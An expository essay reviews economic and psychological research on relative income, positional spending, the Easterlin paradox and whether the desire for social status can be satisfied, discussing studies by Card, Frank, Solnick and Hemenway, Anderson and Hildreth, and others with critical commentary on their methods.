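People may care about how many others earn more than they do, rather than about the average income. In *Money and Happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore tested this with 86,679 observations of British adults between 1997 and 2004. They ranked incomes from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and used each person's rank to predict life satisfaction. Moving from the lowest rank to the highest was associated with a rise in life satisfaction of 0.29 standard deviations. When they analyzed rank and the logarithm of income together, rank still predicted life satisfaction but income did not.

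With the same background information about each person, rank explained only slightly more of the variation in life satisfaction than income did, 8.38 per cent compared with 8.26 per cent. Rank in the whole sample is also income on another scale, so it might do better only because satisfaction doesn't rise exactly with the logarithm of income. But rank also did better when it was measured within regions, age groups, and groups of the same sex and education. These comparisons are more informative because the same income can rank high in one group and low in another.

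When Boyce and colleagues followed the same people over time, the effect of rank was still statistically significant but fell from 0.30 to 0.06. Much of the original link seems to come from lasting differences between people. For example, a naturally cheerful person may both earn more and report a better life.

They also found that rank predicted satisfaction slightly better if each person above counted 1.75 times as much as each person below. A person's score is then

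people below / (people below + 1.75 × people above)

In a group of eleven, the person in the middle scores 5 / (5 + 8.75) = 0.36, so she feels worse placed than she is. Moving from last place to second last adds 0.06, while moving from second place to first adds 0.16. If people judge their position this way, the last steps up raise the score most, which might help explain why successful people go on competing. But the score cannot exceed 1, as under range normalization, so the top earner has nothing more to gain unless she joins a richer group.

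### Finding out what colleagues earn

In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a California newspaper, put the pay of every state employee online. For *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the website, then surveyed all staff three to ten days later. Because the recipients were chosen at random, differences in temperament or local prices can't explain the results.

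The email raised the share of people who had used the site from 19 per cent to almost half. Among the 6,411 people in the analysis, those paid below the median for their department and type of job became about a tenth of a standard deviation less satisfied with their pay and work. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for another job rose by 4.3 percentage points, about a fifth of its usual level. The effects came mostly from the lowest-paid quarter. Since many recipients never looked at the site, the effect on those who did could be up to 3.6 times as large.

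Only about 20 per cent of staff answered the survey, and the email made people a little less likely to answer. A dummy email about the pay of top administrators, which revealed nothing about ordinary colleagues, reduced responses by about as much, so information about colleagues' pay probably did not cause the drop. It is less certain that the result shows a concern for rank, because the measure of satisfaction included a question about whether the person's pay was fair, and someone may be angry at being underpaid for the same work without caring about rank as such.

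People paid above the median were no more satisfied after the email, although the logarithmic formula predicts that they should have been, unless they already knew where they stood. If this result is right, people dislike being behind but get little from being ahead, so a pay rise to the median would satisfy most of the want. The want would then be open-ended only if something else kept renewing it, such as a new set of better-paid colleagues after each promotion.

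Norway's tax records went online in 2001 in a form that let anyone look up anyone else's income. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 to compare richer and poorer people before and after the change. The gap in happiness between them grew by 29 per cent and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent.

A gap can grow because the poor become less happy, because the rich become happier, or both. Card and colleagues' email told Californian employees what their co-workers earned, but did little to change what those co-workers knew about them. In Norway, by contrast, the change let a rich man's neighbours find out that he was rich. They may have treated him with more respect, which could have made him happier even if he never looked up anybody's income.

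### Comparison in the striatum and in monkeys

Surveys can't rule out that people compare themselves with others only when asked to rate their lives. Boyce and colleagues accept that high earners may feel no better than others, and may give themselves higher scores because they assume they must be happier than people who earn less. They cite brain imaging by Fliessbach, Weber and colleagues (2007) as evidence that comparison affects more than survey answers.

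Fliessbach and colleagues scanned the brains of two men simultaneously while they estimated the number of dots on a screen. Each man then saw what he and his partner had earned. For the same payment, activity in a man's ventral striatum was higher if his partner had earned less. The relative coding found in animals choosing between juices therefore seems to extend to what another person gets. But both men were doing the same task, so a man who earned less than his partner may also have been reacting to unfairness.

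Fairness is a less likely explanation in monkeys. Noritake and colleagues (2018) sat two macaques facing each other and showed them pictures that signalled how likely each was to get a drink. When the partner's chances improved and the monkey's own stayed the same, the monkey licked less in anticipation of its own drink, and its dopamine neurons responded less. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain, tracked the two animals' rewards separately.

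A monkey that compares its rewards with a partner's can still drink until it has had enough, as it can with other forms of relative coding. The body sets no limit on how much money a person or their rivals can want, so the standard of comparison can keep rising.

### Whose income counts

People could compare themselves with relatives, colleagues, neighbours or a whole country. Card and colleagues found that, of the new users at the Los Angeles campus who visited the site because of the email, 87 per cent looked up colleagues in their own department, 54 per cent looked at other departments, and only about a quarter looked at other campuses or at well-known employees. The satisfaction results suggest that academics also compare themselves with people outside their department. When Card and colleagues compared academics with others across their campus, those above the median became more satisfied,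 an effect that had not appeared in the comparison within departments.

People may also prefer to look up other people's incomes without being noticed. Since 2014, Norwegians have been able to find out who has searched for their tax records, and Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that this might discourage people from snooping on friends.

Other people's success is sometimes good news. A junior engineer who learns that senior engineers earn twice her salary may feel poorer, or may look forward to being promoted. Card and colleagues model workers who care only about their own pay but treat colleagues' pay as a clue to what they will earn later. The model predicts that these workers will be pleased to learn that they earn less than their colleagues. In the experiment, workers who learned this were less satisfied, although a worker might also be unhappy because she now faces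 an awkward negotiation with her boss.

Other people's income may matter more as a sign of one's own prospects where those prospects are changing quickly. Senik (2004) found that Russians in the turbulent years after communism were more satisfied with their lives when people like them earned more. Clark, Kristensen and Westergård-Nielsen (2009) divided Denmark into about 9,000 small neighbourhoods and found that people were more satisfied with their finances when their neighbours were richer, but also when they themselves ranked higher among those neighbours. Richer neighbours may raise satisfaction because they are a hopeful sign, or because their neighbourhoods have better schools and quieter streets.

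This makes b hard to estimate. If the harm from comparison is 0.5 and the benefit from hope is 0.4, a survey will measure a harm of only 0.1. If the two are equal, others' income will seem not to matter. A neighbour's lottery win avoids the problem, since people learn nothing about their own careers from it. Card and colleagues cite a study by Kuhn and colleagues (2011), which found that people were no less happy after their neighbours won. This counts against a large b among neighbours, though people may resent luck less than they resent a better salary.

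### The Easterlin paradox

Within a group that shares one standard of comparison, richer members can buy more and are also further ahead. The difference in happiness between rich and poor members therefore reflects a + b, and researchers can't use it to separate the effect of buying more (a) from the effect of being further ahead (b). When everyone's income grows at the same rate, their relative positions stay the same, so any rise in average happiness reflects a alone.

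In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer countries tended to be happier at any given time, but that a country did not seem to become happier as it grew richer. Moses Abramovitz named this the Easterlin paradox in 1979 (O'Connor, 2026, *Richard A. Easterlin*). The current definition, by Easterlin and O'Connor (2022), is that happiness is correlated with income among people and among countries at any one time, but that the long-term growth rates of happiness and income are not significantly related (given in Happier Lives Institute, *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*).

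Between 1973 and 2004, real income per person in the United States almost doubled, but average happiness showed essentially no trend. If a were 1 and b were 0.5, Americans should have gained almost 0.69, or two-thirds of what one person gains by doubling her income alone. The lack of a trend suggests that a is close to zero, unless something else made life worse over the same years. Clark and colleagues found a different pattern in East Germany, where incomes and life satisfaction both rose considerably in the decade after reunification, although reunification changed much more than incomes. Their version in which the benefit of consumption levels off can fit both cases, because extra goods still matter at East German incomes but hardly matter at American ones.

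The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers dispute the paradox. They find that happiness rises with income at a similar rate within countries and between them, and that it also rises as countries grow richer. Since comparing people within a country measures a + b and growth over time measures a, similar results would mean that b is close to zero. For Easterlin to be right, a would have to be close to zero and b positive.

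Much of the dispute is about data. In Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again*, Wolfers argued that Easterlin and his co-authors got their result only by combining surveys that were not comparable, including an American question about happiness and a Japanese one about "circumstances at home". Easterlin replied that his critics had mistaken booms and recoveries for long-term growth. Happiness does rise and fall with the economy over a few years, so if a country is surveyed first in a slump and then in a boom, growth will seem to bring happiness. More recently, defenders of the paradox have found no meaningful long-run link between growth and happiness, even in less developed countries.

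Setting *a* to zero doesn't explain why people in rich countries are happier than people in poor ones, which is part of the paradox. Clark and colleagues suggest that people also compare their country with others. But then a country that grows faster than the rest should become happier as it overtakes them, which contradicts the current definition of the paradox. Defenders need a further explanation, perhaps that rich countries have advantages, such as better government, that growth alone doesn't bring.

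Another possibility is that people get used to what they have. The standard in the formula would then be a person's own past income instead of other people's. This also predicts a flat national trend once people have adjusted, but the two explanations make different predictions about someone who gets rich while others don't. She stays happier for as long as she is ahead if she compares herself with others, but the gain fades if she compares herself with her past.

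Part of the latest exchange concerns how small an effect can be and still matter. Founders Pledge's *Does Economic Growth Meaningfully Improve Well-being?* accepts Easterlin's low estimates and applies them to a country with the population of Ethiopia. It assumes an extra percentage point of growth every year for forty years, and finds a very large total gain in happiness across the population. In the formula, this growth makes incomes 49 per cent higher than they would have been, which adds 0.4 × a to each person's utility. A statistically insignificant result is compatible with a small positive a as well as with zero, so flat national trends do not establish that wellbeing has satiated.

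An individual has no satiation point under either side's values for a and b. If Easterlin is right, she can always gain by moving further ahead of others, and if Stevenson and Wolfers are right, she can always gain from what more money buys. She would reach a satiation point on this formula only if a and b were both zero. The two sides disagree about whether everyone can gain at once.

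## Goods whose value depends on having more than others

When one household spends to get ahead of its neighbours, the neighbours fall behind unless they spend more too. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen used the term conspicuous consumption for buying expensive things to show that one can afford them. A hand-made silver spoon works no better than a cheap machine-made one, but it impresses guests more. Veblen thought no general rise in wealth could satisfy the desire behind such purchases, because each person wants to own more than everyone else.

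Hirsch, who coined the term positional good in 1976, was more concerned with scarce things such as top jobs. Frank sets out an argument in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) he first made formally in 1985. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, as pollution does. If a man buys a bigger house, his neighbours' houses seem smaller, and he has no reason to take this into account. Frank concludes that people spend too much on positional goods and too little on everything else.

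### Scarce goods and signals of rank

A seafront plot is scarce by nature. Its owner enjoys the view whether or not she cares about outdoing anyone, and she may well not want a second plot. But if a town has ten plots and a hundred families want one, ninety families will go without. If every family's income doubles, they can all double their bids, and the same ten families will live by the sea at twice the price. Candidates for head of a hospital compete in a similar way, but with qualifications and long hours.

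Factories, on the other hand, can make as many watches as people will buy. A £5,000 watch signals rank only while few people own one. If it becomes common, its owner needs a more expensive one to make the same impression. Whether her watch is good enough depends on what other people own, unlike the number of seafront plots that would be enough for her.

A large house may impress visitors, but it may also bring a place at a good school. Frank points out that the median household has to keep up with local spending on housing or send its children to below-average schools, so parents can join the competition without envying anyone. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, he argues that many positional externalities cause large, tangible economic costs as well as bad feelings.

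### A spending game for two households

Suppose two households, A and B, each have £100 a week to spend. A more impressive car costs an extra £20 a week and is no better to drive. Having a more impressive car than the other household is worth £30 a week to a household, and having a less impressive one is as bad as losing £30 a week. The table shows how well off each household is, with A's result first.

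| | B keeps its old car | B buys the impressive car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps its old car | 100, 100 | 70, 110 |
| A buys the impressive car | 110, 70 | 80, 80 |

A is better off buying the car whether B doesn't buy one (110 rather than 100) or does (80 rather than 70). The same is true for B, so both households buy the car. They end up level, and each is £20 a week poorer than if neither had bought it.

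If a more impressive model comes out for another £20, they face the same choice again. They will stop when the next £20 matters more to them than getting ahead, perhaps because they would have to give up their holiday. They will have reached the limit of what they can afford rather than satiation, so a pay rise for both could restart the competition.

The competition can continue even if everyone wants only a small lead. In a later survey by the economist Sara Solnick, Americans seemed to want to be what the University of Vermont called "just ahead of the Joneses". Suppose two households each want their car to be worth just £100 more than the other's. Either would be satisfied if the other stopped spending, but they cannot both be £100 ahead. Similarly, if each of a hundred households wants only to be in the richer half of the town, each has a satiation point given what the others have, but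 fifty will be disappointed however rich the town becomes.

The result changes if people only want to avoid being behind, as the experiment with Californian employees suggested. Suppose being ahead is worth nothing but being behind still costs £30. A household that buys the car alone ends up with 80 instead of 100, so neither has a reason to buy first. But if one household buys it anyway, the other does better by buying one too, ending up with 80 rather than 70, so everyone can be level with either the old cars or the expensive ones.

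In Frank's account, rich people can start this process by building larger houses. People who earn slightly less then come to expect larger houses too, and when they build them, they raise expectations for the next group down.

The game leaves out what the £20 would otherwise have bought. If it would have paid for a longer holiday, and neighbours compare holidays as keenly as cars, a household that buys the car gains rank in cars but loses it in holidays. Frank accepts that there would be no arms race if people compared themselves equally in everything, so his argument requires rank to matter more for some goods than for others.

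### Choosing between two worlds

Frank illustrates the difference with two thought experiments. The first offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. The second offers a choice between four weeks' holiday when others have six and two weeks when others have one. Most people choose four weeks, even though others would have more.

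Solnick and David Hemenway asked students, faculty and staff questions of this kind in *Is More Always Better?* (1998). Attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and holidays were the least positional. People also made more positional choices for their children than for themselves. The economist Robin Hanson complained on Overcoming Bias that a book by Frank gave no evidence that some activities involve more status-seeking than others, then quoted these results later the same day in *Mea Culpa*.

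Solnick and Hemenway (2005), in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, asked about a wider range of goods. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. According to readers of Overcoming Bias who quoted the survey, 33 per cent chose the lower income. When all the amounts were four times as large, 48 per cent did. For interview outfits, 62 per cent chose to be ahead, while health and safety were among the least positional subjects.

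They also found that public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, were more positional than private ones. This complicates Frank's contrast between larger houses and more expensive cars on one side and public goods such as better schools on the other. If neighbourhoods compete over playgrounds, moving money from houses to playgrounds may shift the competition without reducing it.

These questions do not compare goods on equal terms. Suppose a person values each world at x − gy, where x is what she has, y is what others have on average, and g is how much what others have matters to her. If g is 0, she ignores what others have, and if g is 1, she gains nothing when everyone gets the same increase. She chooses the world where she is ahead if g is greater than the amount she gives up divided by how much less others have on average in that world.

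| Question | What she gives up | How much less others have | Value of g above which she chooses to be ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank, houses | 1,000 sq ft | 4,000 sq ft | 0.25 |
| Frank, holidays | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 0.40 |
| Solnick and Hemenway, lower incomes | $50,000 | $175,000 | 0.29 |

Someone with g = 0.3 for both houses and holidays would give the answers Frank describes, so his two questions can't show that houses are more positional than holidays.

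Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, avoided this problem by setting the threshold at 0.33 for every good. She also added a world in which everyone had the same amount, for people who dislike inequality. Of 1,119 Americans, 55 per cent chose to be ahead in scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, 43 per cent in monthly income, and 25 per cent each in houses and holidays.

This casts some doubt on Frank's main example, but other surveys find differences between houses and holidays. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, found that houses and cars were more positional than holidays and insurance, though rank mattered considerably for those too. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, got results in France that were mostly consistent with Solnick and Hemenway's.

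Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, surveyed 1,552 people in Germany, many more than most earlier researchers had, and let them answer that they had no preference. About 33 per cent chose to be ahead in income, 25 per cent in leisure and 16 per cent in debt, where being ahead meant owing less than others. The income and debt questions both had a threshold of 0.25, so comparing these two is fairer, and the difference between them supports the claim that rank matters more for some things than for others.

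### What the answers measure

People may choose to have more than others for reasons other than rank. Behringer and colleagues asked people to choose between working 38 hours a week while others worked 41, and working 35 hours while others worked 32. The first option gives them less free time, but more than others have. Those who believed that hard work brings success were more likely to choose it, perhaps because they wanted to work longer whatever others did. Similarly, someone may want a higher SAT score than others only to get into university.

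To find out whether comparison was involved, Behringer and colleagues also asked people how much they compared themselves with others. Each extra point on a seven-point scale raised the chance of choosing to be ahead by 3.7 percentage points for income and 4.0 for a child's IQ. The effect was smaller for leisure and not statistically significant for debt. This supports the usual reading of the income and IQ questions, although the scale relies on self-reports.

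Some people may also misread the question, which holds purchasing power constant. One reader of Overcoming Bias still argued that the person on $50,000 would be richer in real terms, because the world contains a fixed amount of goods. The choices in these surveys were hypothetical, and Mageli, who paid participants the same whatever they answered, recommends repeating the test with choices that have real consequences.

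The questions about different incomes are the most relevant to satiation. If people want money mainly for what it buys until they are comfortable, and then mainly for rank, more should choose to be ahead when the incomes on offer are high. Solnick and Hemenway's figures of 33 and 48 per cent fit this prediction, but Mageli notes that earlier researchers asked the same people about both income levels without randomizing the order. When she assigned the levels at random, the share choosing to be ahead rose from 40 per cent at the lowest incomes to 45 per cent at the highest. She found no such rise for houses, even though the largest were over 12,000 square feet. The desire to be ahead in income therefore seems to last as incomes rise, and may grow a little.

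### What people buy when their neighbours get richer

The Dutch Postcode Lottery provides evidence from real spending. Each week it picks a postcode, which has 19 households on average, and gives cash and a new BMW to the residents who have bought tickets. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues explain in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* that about a third of the households in a typical winning postcode receive a prize worth about eight months' income. The others get nothing, so any change in their spending cannot come from extra income of their own.

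In the published version of *The effects of lottery prizes on winners and their neighbours*, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011) report that non-participants living next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption than other non-participants. In an earlier version (2008), they also found an effect on renovations to the outside of homes. Neighbours can see cars and house fronts, so these findings fit Veblen's account well. But people might also buy a car because a neighbour's new one gave them the idea, without wanting to match him.

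Card and colleagues cite this research as finding that neighbours were no less happy. That is harder to fit with the game, in which a household that has to spend more to keep up is worse off. Perhaps the people who bought cars enjoyed them, or perhaps the harm was too small to detect.

Frank offers broader evidence from American housing. The median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, which he says is more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict from median earnings. He takes this as a sign that rich people's larger houses raised the standard for people with less money. However, the median buyer of a new house may be richer than the median earner, and easier mortgages could also have helped people buy bigger houses. Frank adds that counties with more unequal earnings have higher house prices, higher bankruptcy rates and longer commutes,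 but these counties may differ in other ways too.

Comparison may also affect how much people work. In a study by Neumark and Postlewaite (1998) that Frank cites, women were 16 to 25 per cent more likely to seek paid work if their sister's husband earned more than their own.

### Whether new rankings create more winners

People can sometimes escape a losing competition by changing whom they compare themselves with. One reader of the blog Overcoming Bias stops associating with people when keeping up with them costs too much, which is less expensive than buying a bigger house. People can also create new rankings. If one friend cooks better, the other plays better chess, and each cares most about what she does best, both can feel ahead.

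Frank's work on pay suggests another way for both sides to gain. Suppose one worker produces £120 a day and a colleague produces £80, but their firm pays them £110 and £90. The more productive worker in effect pays £10 for the higher rank, and the colleague gets £10 for accepting the lower one. If the more productive worker would have paid £15 and the colleague would have accepted £5, each is £5 better off. Frank says pay within firms is widely observed to vary less than productivity, as this account predicts. Firms might also even out pay because they can't measure productivity well or because they want to seem fair.

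Status can therefore be zero-sum as a ranking even when people's well-being is not. Each firm still has only one top place, and a new chess club with ten members has one champion and nine people below her. More clubs mean more champions, but each champion outranks fewer people, and her title may not satisfy her wish for respect if nobody outside the club cares about chess.

New rankings do not reduce competition for goods that are scarce by nature. A family that stops competing over houses may lose its place at a good school, and winning a chess title does not help anyone get a seafront plot. The objection is therefore strongest for watches and other signals of rank, which matter only to people who pay attention to them.

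A tax on positional spending would help test the theory. In the original game, a tax of £15 a week raises the cost of the impressive car to £35, which is more than the £30 gained by buying it. Neither household buys the car, and both have 100 instead of 80, even though the tax raises no money. But if the car were much nicer to drive, the tax could leave the households worse off. They might also compete in other ways. Another reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that people who could not buy a better position might spend more time waxing their cars, renovating their homes or lifting weights.

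## Whether the desire for status is ever satisfied

People who compete over cars or chess titles may really want the respect these bring. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland think people want respect for its own sake, and call the desire for status a fundamental motive. But a fundamental motive can be easy to satisfy, as thirst is, so this claim alone does not explain why anyone would keep wanting more status.

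### The case for a fundamental motive

Anderson and colleagues take four criteria for a fundamental motive from earlier theories of motivation. Satisfying the motive must affect a person's long-term wellbeing and health, not just her mood. The motive must drive many kinds of behaviour in many settings. People must want its object for its own sake, unlike a child who wants ice cream partly because she is hungry. Finally, the motive must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, although some people may feel it more strongly than others. None of these criteria concerns whether the motive has a satiation point.

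Much of the evidence on wellbeing comes from studies by Anderson, Kraus and others (2012) in friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods. They measured status partly by asking group members whom they respected and admired. People one standard deviation higher in status were, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher in wellbeing. The researchers also followed business students into their first jobs after graduation. The students became happier if they gained status in the move and less happy if they lost it.

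The main rival explanation is that people seek respect because they want others to like and accept them. Respect and liking are at least different, since a person can love a friend without looking up to him. In the 2012 studies, status still predicted wellbeing after the researchers allowed for how liked and accepted people felt. In one experiment, people imagined meeting someone with either very high or very low standing. Those who felt higher in status by comparison reported greater wellbeing but felt no more accepted.

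Anderson and colleagues also separate status from money and power, which predict happiness only weakly. They argue that these weak links don't count against their theory, because a person's income compared with the whole country's is a poor measure of how much the people around her respect her. This is reasonable, but some of their own evidence doesn't isolate respect either. They cite many studies in which people higher up in an organization had better morale, and such people usually have more power and pay as well as more respect. Anderson and colleagues advise caution about the role of power in these studies.

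Tay and Diener (2011) studied more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected predicted long-term feelings better than meeting any other need did. The survey asked people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something. Everyone in a country could answer yes to both questions, so this need may well be satiable. It also differs from a desire to rank above other people.

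### Wanting more respect than others

*Striving for superiority* (Anderson and Hildreth, 2016) tested whether people want a high level of respect or more respect than others have. If they only want a high level, everyone in a group can be satisfied at once. For example, a scientific team might defer to one member on theory, another on statistics and a third on writing.

In one experiment, 226 students in groups of about five rated one another after reading made-up personality and test scores. The researchers then gave each student false results. These showed the student's own rating as either 4 or 6 out of 7, and the average rating of the others as either 4 or 6. Afterwards the students answered questions about their mood, life satisfaction and self-esteem, and the researchers combined the answers into one measure of wellbeing.

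Students felt better when their own rating was high and when the others in their group had low ratings. Students who were the only one in their group with a 6 felt better than those in groups where everyone had a 6, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth concluded that the students cared only about their status relative to others.

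That conclusion is too strong. Each condition had fewer than sixty students, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from a high rating. A 6 also means less if everyone gets one, because it suggests that the raters were generous. The researchers had also told the students that the ratings would help decide who led a later exercise, so a student with the only 6 may have been pleased at the prospect of leading.

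The experiment also compared a two-point lead only with no lead, so it could not show whether a student who was two points ahead would have preferred to be three points ahead, as we would expect if the desire for status has no limit.

Anderson and Hildreth then surveyed 715 people online, giving each a single choice between two groups. In group A, the person's own status was 5 and everyone else's averaged 6. In group B, everyone else's averaged 4, and the person's own status varied between respondents. The researchers assumed that people value a group at x / y^g, where x is their own status, y is the average status of the others, and g is again how much the others' status matters. Here, if g is 1, only the ratio of x to y matters.

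| Own status in B | Others' status in B | Value of g at which A and B are equally good | Share choosing B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 4.00 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 4.00 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 4.00 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 4.00 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 27% |

Anderson and Hildreth estimated an average g of 0.52 from these answers, meaning that relative status mattered about as much as absolute status. But in the last row, a person is less respected in B than in A, and the ratio of their respect to other people's is five-sixths in both. The 27 per cent who still chose B may have looked at the gap in points, which is smaller in B, or answered carelessly. Anderson and Hildreth counted these respondents as caring only about relative status, so this group contributes 0.27 of the 0.52.

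Card and colleagues' Californian employees seemed to hate being behind but get nothing from being ahead. Someone like that would often choose B, as would someone who wants to be on top, because choosing A always meant ranking below the others. In Anderson and Hildreth's work, the clearest evidence that people enjoy being ahead is the comparison that narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Whether having status increases the desire for it

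If people can get enough status, those who have a lot of it should want it less. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, asked 680 adults how much other people admired them and how much they wanted status. Those who felt more admired wanted status slightly more (a correlation of 0.16), whereas those who felt more included (liked and accepted by others) wanted inclusion slightly less (−0.08).

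A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the differences between people, and it may arise because people who want status work harder to get it. The survey items are a bigger problem. One was "Above all, I want to be successful". A respected surgeon who wants to stay respected could agree strongly without wanting more respect than she has. A better test would be to ask people how much status they would like and compare that with how much they have.

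Research on wealth has produced a similar result and has a similar problem. *More you have more you want*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes studies by Wang, Jetten and Steffens (2020). In surveys of over 1,000 Americans and of more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions, richer people expressed a stronger desire for wealth. The researchers then asked people to imagine starting a new life in a fictitious society, Bimboola, and randomly assigned them to be wealthy or less wealthy there. The wealthy group chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury holidays, while the other group chose among shabby houses, old cars and cheap outings. Afterwards, the wealthy group reported a greater desire for wealth.

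Random assignment means the result can't be due to ambitious people becoming rich. But people who have just spent time choosing a mansion may answer as they think a rich person would. The wealthy group also agreed more that their wealth defined who they were, and the researchers think this is why they wanted more of it. In the University of Queensland's *More you have more you want* (2019), Jetten warned that rich people could lose their sense of self along with their money in an economic crisis. That would give them a reason to hold on to their wealth, but not necessarily to want more.

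Lacking status may also increase the desire for it. Scientific American describes an experiment by Rucker and Galinsky in which people wrote about a time they felt either powerful or powerless. Those who wrote about feeling powerless offered to pay more for products that signal high status, such as a fancy pen or a fur coat.

### Two theories of self-esteem

Two theories treat self-esteem as a gauge of social position but differ on which part of that position it measures. According to sociometer theory, self-esteem tracks inclusion. When others exclude a person, her self-esteem falls, which prompts her to be friendlier until her inclusion returns to its best level.

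*Self-Esteem as a Hierometer*, by Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, sets out the second theory, in which self-esteem tracks status and helps a person decide whether to compete for more. Competing is risky, and someone with few allies or resources may do better to give way. High status should therefore encourage a person to seek more, and low status discourage her. In experiments, changes in status and in inclusion each affected self-esteem even after researchers controlled for the other, so self-esteem may well track both.

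Sociometer theory treats self-esteem as a gauge of social inclusion, but a gauge need not have a set point. A car's fuel gauge shows how full the tank is, not how much fuel the driver wants. Whether there is a set point depends on how people respond to the reading, and sociometer theory includes something close to one. If a woman's inclusion is 4, her target is 10, and she closes half the gap each month, her inclusion rises to 7, then 8.5, then 9.25, and she makes less effort as she nears the target. For a strict set point, too much inclusion would also have to be worse than the right amount.

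Hierometer theory does not include a target level of status at which people are satisfied. If a woman's status is 8 and her confidence helps her to increase it by 10 per cent a month, it rises to 8.8, then 9.7, then 10.6, and keeps rising, though rivals may stop her. If she loses a contest, her status falls and she should become less ambitious. Under this theory, people can therefore stop seeking status without ever having had enough of it.

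The positive correlation between having status and wanting it fits hierometer theory and counts against an older account, dominance theory, which implies that people should want status more when they have less. This support is modest because the correlation is weak and the questions did not ask whether people wanted more status. The experiment on powerlessness supports dominance theory instead, although a person who feels too weak to win a contest might still buy a fancy pen.

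### Middle ranks, recognition and loss

Many people do not seem desperate for the highest status. In Mahadevan and colleagues' survey of 680 adults, the average desire for status was 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. Anderson, Willer and others (2012) asked when people prefer lower status. However, Anderson and Hildreth give this work little weight because it measured the position people felt obliged to take rather than the one they wanted.

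People may also have good reason to hide their desire for status. In two studies reported in *Be careful what you wish for*, Choi and Anderson (2024) asked 516 workers to rate three colleagues each. The workers gave somewhat less respect and admiration to colleagues who seemed to want status more, mainly because they thought these colleagues were more selfish. In the larger study, the penalty was greater for women than for men.

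In a follow-up experiment, Choi and Anderson had people read about a hardworking and pleasant colleague called Kevin or Katherine. Readers gave the colleague less status if they learned that this behaviour came from a desire for status instead of a desire for achievement.

People who hold back because they have found that seeking status openly can lower it have not had enough status. People who have given up after losing contests, as hierometer theory predicts, may look just as content. To identify true satiation of choice, a researcher would have to offer people a higher rank that they could accept without competing or appearing ambitious, and see who turned it down.

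If recognition satisfied people, high performers should ease off after receiving it. Mahadevan and colleagues describe a study by Ager and others (2017) of German fighter pilots in the Second World War. After an armed forces bulletin praised a pilot who had shot down ten British planes in a day, his former peers tried harder. The aces among them shot down many more planes and survived just as often, while the others did little better than before and died at a higher rate.

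The aces already had high standing and still responded to the news. But the bulletin had honoured someone else, which may have made them feel they had fallen behind. A better test of satiation would measure how pilots performed after the bulletin praised them.

Fear of losing status could also keep people competing. Anderson and colleagues predict in their review that people react strongly to potential losses of status. If losing a rank hurts more than gaining one pleases, a person at the top might work hard just to stay there, much as Hobbes suggested. The business students' wellbeing rose when they gained status and fell when they lost it, which shows that losses matter but not that they matter more than gains.

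*For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a model of narcissism in which people can satisfy the desire for status only briefly, because hierarchies keep changing. Even people with high status have to keep acting to maintain or improve their position. But a desire that returns can still have a satiation point, as hunger does. On this account, a person may have enough status for now and still need to defend it later.

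### Prestige and dominance

Status, as Anderson and colleagues define it, is close to what other researchers call prestige. Dominance, by contrast, is rank gained by frightening others. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) say that human rank depends on both reputation and intimidation.

Researchers disagree about how much competence and conflict each matter for gaining status. In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) compare theories based on competence, theories based on conflict, and theories that allow for both. They argue that these theories give different weight to qualities such as the ability to benefit others.

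Anderson and colleagues leave studies of dominance out of their review, and say that few scholars, if any, believe people have a fundamental need to influence others through fear. Their evidence therefore does not support Hobbes's claim about an endless desire for power. Rank based on admiration and rank based on fear may also have different limits. Choi and Anderson's results suggest that colleagues can stop admiring someone who seems greedy for admiration. It is harder for subordinates to stop obeying a boss they fear, though the boss has to keep them afraid.

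### Respect and socioeconomic position

Mahadevan and colleagues argue that respect should affect self-esteem more than socioeconomic position (education, income and occupation) does. People mostly mix with others of similar education and income, so differences in respect are the ones they notice every day. Mahadevan and colleagues give the example of two graduate students in the same department who have the same qualifications and pay. If one is brilliant and the other mediocre, their colleagues will probably listen to the first and ignore the second.

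Across five studies of 2,018 people, respect and admiration predicted self-esteem more strongly than socioeconomic position did. In an experiment, giving people a higher socioeconomic position also made them feel more respected, which seemed to account for much of the effect on self-esteem. The stronger link with respect may come partly from how it was measured, since people who feel good about themselves may also assume that others respect them. The experiments show that both kinds of standing affect self-esteem, but the size of each effect depends partly on how large a change the researchers created.

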